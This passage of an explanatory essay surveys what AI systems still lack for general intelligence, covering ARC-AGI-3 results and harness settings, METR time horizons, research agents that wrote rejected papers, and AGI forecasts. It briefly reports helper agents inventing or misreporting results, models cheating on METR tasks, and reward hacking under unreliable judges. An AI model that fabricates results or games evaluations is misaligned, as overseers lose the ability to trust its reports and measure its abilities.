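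Failing to remember corrections matters more in some jobs than in others. A model can translate a contract without remembering the previous one, but an assistant that repeatedly needs the same correction is a poor replacement for an employee. When Patel asked what would take a decade to get right, Karpathy compared an AI agent to an intern and listed this among the agent's shortcomings: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

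Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might take the form of an adapter that keeps adjusting as the system gains experience. The main weights stay fixed, so the new training could not overwrite them. But the adapter is also a network, and training it on Tuesday's work could overwrite what it learned on Monday. A developer could keep a separate adapter for each week, but would then need a way to choose among hundreds of them. If engineers solved this, AI systems could benefit from long-term memory more than people do, because what one copy learned from one customer could in principle go to every other copy.

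### Unfamiliar environments

People can often work out what to do in a new situation by trying things, and ARC Prize's tests are meant to measure this ability. In ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5%, using models that trained further on each puzzle's own examples. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and its puzzles are harder, taking people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

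Commercial reasoning models then improved quickly on both tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its next test, suggests that some of this progress may have come from practice on very similar puzzles. The puzzle files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its prompt mentioned neither the name of the test nor this code, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". A developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, so that a new test puzzle closely resembles ones the model has already practised on.

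ARC-AGI-3 uses small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. The games use no words or cultural symbols, only ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry, and each has at least six levels that build on one another.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as

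(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A system that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count.

The best frontier model scored 0.37% when the test launched in March 2026, or 0.5% according to the paper's April revision. Duke University researchers helped test whether custom software around the model would raise scores. With a setup written by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, evidently because the programmers had supplied the understanding of the first game.

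By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that its model's low score was partly due to the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 past screens.

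OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of its history. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI ran this test itself, and scores on the public games are not comparable with those on the hidden ones. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The often-repeated claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that people managed to solve every game, not that a typical person would score 100%.

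Chollet accepted the main point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings that any customer can use to be fair, and rules out only harnesses that someone has built for the test. ARC Prize now publishes two scores. Its Standard harness, the same for every company, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both for the model that OpenAI released in September 2026:

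| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Most of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore seems to come from memory. When Astra could keep its own thoughts, its score hardly depended on how long it reasoned before each move, but when it had to rely on written notes, its score varied widely. The notes were often very compact, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", but a player who relies on notes will sometimes leave out something that matters later.

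The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass under it. The Provider Adapter result is closer to the human test, since human players could remember what they had been thinking. With that harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level, and about half as many on average. This baseline is easier to beat than the one The Decoder described at launch, which was the second-best of ten players. Still, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines after machines learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that this did not happen.

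This is strong evidence against the claim that models built on text cannot handle anything new. It also weakens an argument in *ARC-AGI-3* that models reason well only in fields where they have both plenty of knowledge and exact feedback, since these games offer little of either. But the result does not show how many similar games Astra played in training. The games are also small, follow fixed rules and can always be won. ARC Prize cites these limits in declining to call Astra an AGI.

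### Long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are neither caught nor correlated, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability

*p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It has about an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and at least an 80% chance only if the task has 22 steps or fewer.

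Both assumptions matter a great deal. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.1% per step, and completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. Correlation between errors can also help. An agent that completely misunderstands one task in a hundred, and makes no mistakes in the others, gets 99% of its steps right and also finishes 99% of its tasks.

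Real agents lie somewhere between these cases, so it is better to measure whole tasks. METR does this with its time horizons, by giving models tasks that take skilled people anything from seconds to many hours. It then fits a curve equivalent to

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time that a person needs, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

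In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. The two estimates imply a *b* of about 0.58, at which the model would still complete about a fifth of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with one in a thousand under a constant error rate. Length alone therefore does not explain the failures. Some fairly short tasks probably contain something the model cannot do, while some long ones consist of work it does easily or can check as it goes.

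The 50% horizon has grown very fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered recent figures by up to 20%. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The January figures implied a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon.

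METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so estimating it requires many tasks that the model fails, and METR has few that are long enough. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The estimates also come mainly from software tasks that a program can score, while a person's working week includes much work that can't be scored this way.

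### Research without an answer key

Tasks are hardest to score when nobody knows the answer in advance. To test AI agents on such tasks, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when changes in a table's data could make a model's predictions unreliable. An agent could not find the answers online, and the people who had spent months on each question could judge its work.

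Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and free use of the web to write a conference paper. The original authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' initial ideas also resembled the researchers' own.

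The two agents failed mainly by giving up good ideas too early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent much of the remaining time arguing that no method of the kind it had sought would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second agent's paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their budgets for model use.

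Feedback did not help much. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped heavily with those of the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents needed to start again, but they only added caveats and narrowed their claims. They also lost track of their instructions over several days, partly because compaction dropped or buried them. Compaction had helped a lot in ARC-AGI-3, where a game lasts a few hundred moves and a summary can hold most of what matters.

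Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent found a better dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no new contribution. This second failure makes it less likely that a faulty setup caused the failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Some of the core team disclose that they had already argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The models are also no longer the newest. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led an independent index of model intelligence, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models.

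Other evidence looks more favorable to AI systems. A paper by an AI system passed review at a conference workshop in 2025, and another, produced with some human help, reached the main proceedings of a language conference. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and review decisions are partly random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI agents have also beaten expert results when the goal was to improve a single number, such as the time it takes to train a small language model. The new proofs in mathematics are similar, since a program can check a proof. People disagree about how much AI research consists of improving a known number and how much consists of choosing what to measure.

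### What the four freedoms could do

Engineers can choose an AI system's goals, build it from parts, prune it and train it on the human record, which helps much more with some of these barriers than with others.

| Barrier | Chosen objective | Separable parts | Pruning | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning after release | Rewards for notes that prove useful later | Adapters that hold new knowledge beside fixed weights | Little | Old text to replay, so that new training does not overwrite it |
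| Unfamiliar environments | Rewards for success in thousands of simulated worlds | Memory and code tools around the model | Less reliance on remembered answers, if a "cognitive core" works | General concepts, but not the new rules |
| Long tasks | Rewards for finishing whole jobs and repairing errors | A separate checker | Cheaper models, so more checks for the same money | Few complete records of long work |
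| Open-ended research | Rewards for good research, if anyone can score it reliably | Separate reviewers and fresh agents | No clear benefit | Finished papers, but few abandoned attempts |

Choosing the objective looks most useful for unfamiliar environments and long tasks, because a program can often check whether an agent has won a game or finished a job. Research quality is harder to score, but Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of it could bring quick progress through reinforcement learning. The AI reviewers might be such a judge. They rejected both bad papers, but so would a reviewer that rejected everything. Training against an unreliable judge would also encourage reward hacking.

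Modularity has the best record so far. Changing how the harness handled memory nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, with no change to the model's weights. In another ARC Prize experiment, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one to find routes, one to handle combat and one to predict patrols, then compared its predictions with what happened on screen.

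A checker can also raise reliability, provided that its mistakes differ from the agent's. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five because it had been instructed to check their work. However, a second copy of the same model is likely to share many of the first one's blind spots. The research agents also did not restart their projects, even though they could have handed them to a fresh helper.

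Pruning contributes least. It could make room for more checking by lowering costs, but its most interesting use, Karpathy's cognitive core, is still speculative.

Training on the human record gives a system a starting point for overcoming all four barriers, and it is the one design freedom that developers have already used heavily. However, the record leaves out most abandoned attempts, from which the research agents might have learned when an idea was worth more time.

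### Two readings of the evidence

Yann LeCun thinks present systems lack something basic. In a September 2026 interview with the French magazine *Alliancy*, he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn to predict how the physical world will change and then plan with those predictions. That same month, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed that Astra was an AGI. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so he is committed to a standard that a machine could meet.

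Karpathy's view is milder than theirs. He told Patel that the remaining problems are "tractable" but difficult, and that solving them will take about a decade. He said this estimate came mostly from intuition, after some 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects much faster progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". His company sells AI systems, but he argued in the essay for slowing down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in April 2026 that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

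ARC-AGI-3 partly supports both readings. People who expect fast progress can point out that scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in six months, on a test designed to expose what models lacked. Those who think something is missing can reply that the games are tiny and that playing them does not change Astra's weights. Models have now beaten three ARC tests in turn, and each time critics have had to look for the missing ingredient somewhere harder to measure. This is a reason to doubt confident claims about what these methods can never do, but it does not show that nothing is missing.

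The fast forecasts come from extending the trend in time horizons. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026 and doubling every four months, the 50% horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in spring 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2028. If it doubled every seven months instead, as it did on average between 2019 and 2025, it would reach a working year in 2030. Requiring 80% reliability would add 14 months at the faster rate, if the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays as wide as it was for Claude Opus 4.5. These dates assume that the trend continues well beyond the range METR can measure and applies to work other than software.

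Published forecasts are spread much more widely, partly because they concern different things:

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | An AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a target |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
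| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Karpathy | Agents that could do an employee's job | About a decade from October 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Clark gave his figures in May 2026, and the Metaculus dates are from July. Metaculus's question about the first general system also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, so some of the four-year gap between the site's two dates is due to the robotics requirement.

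The institute's experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it arrives before 2100. This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which they think it is more likely than not must be later. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But its definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation that proved hard to automate would delay the date even if machines had long ago overtaken people in all the others.
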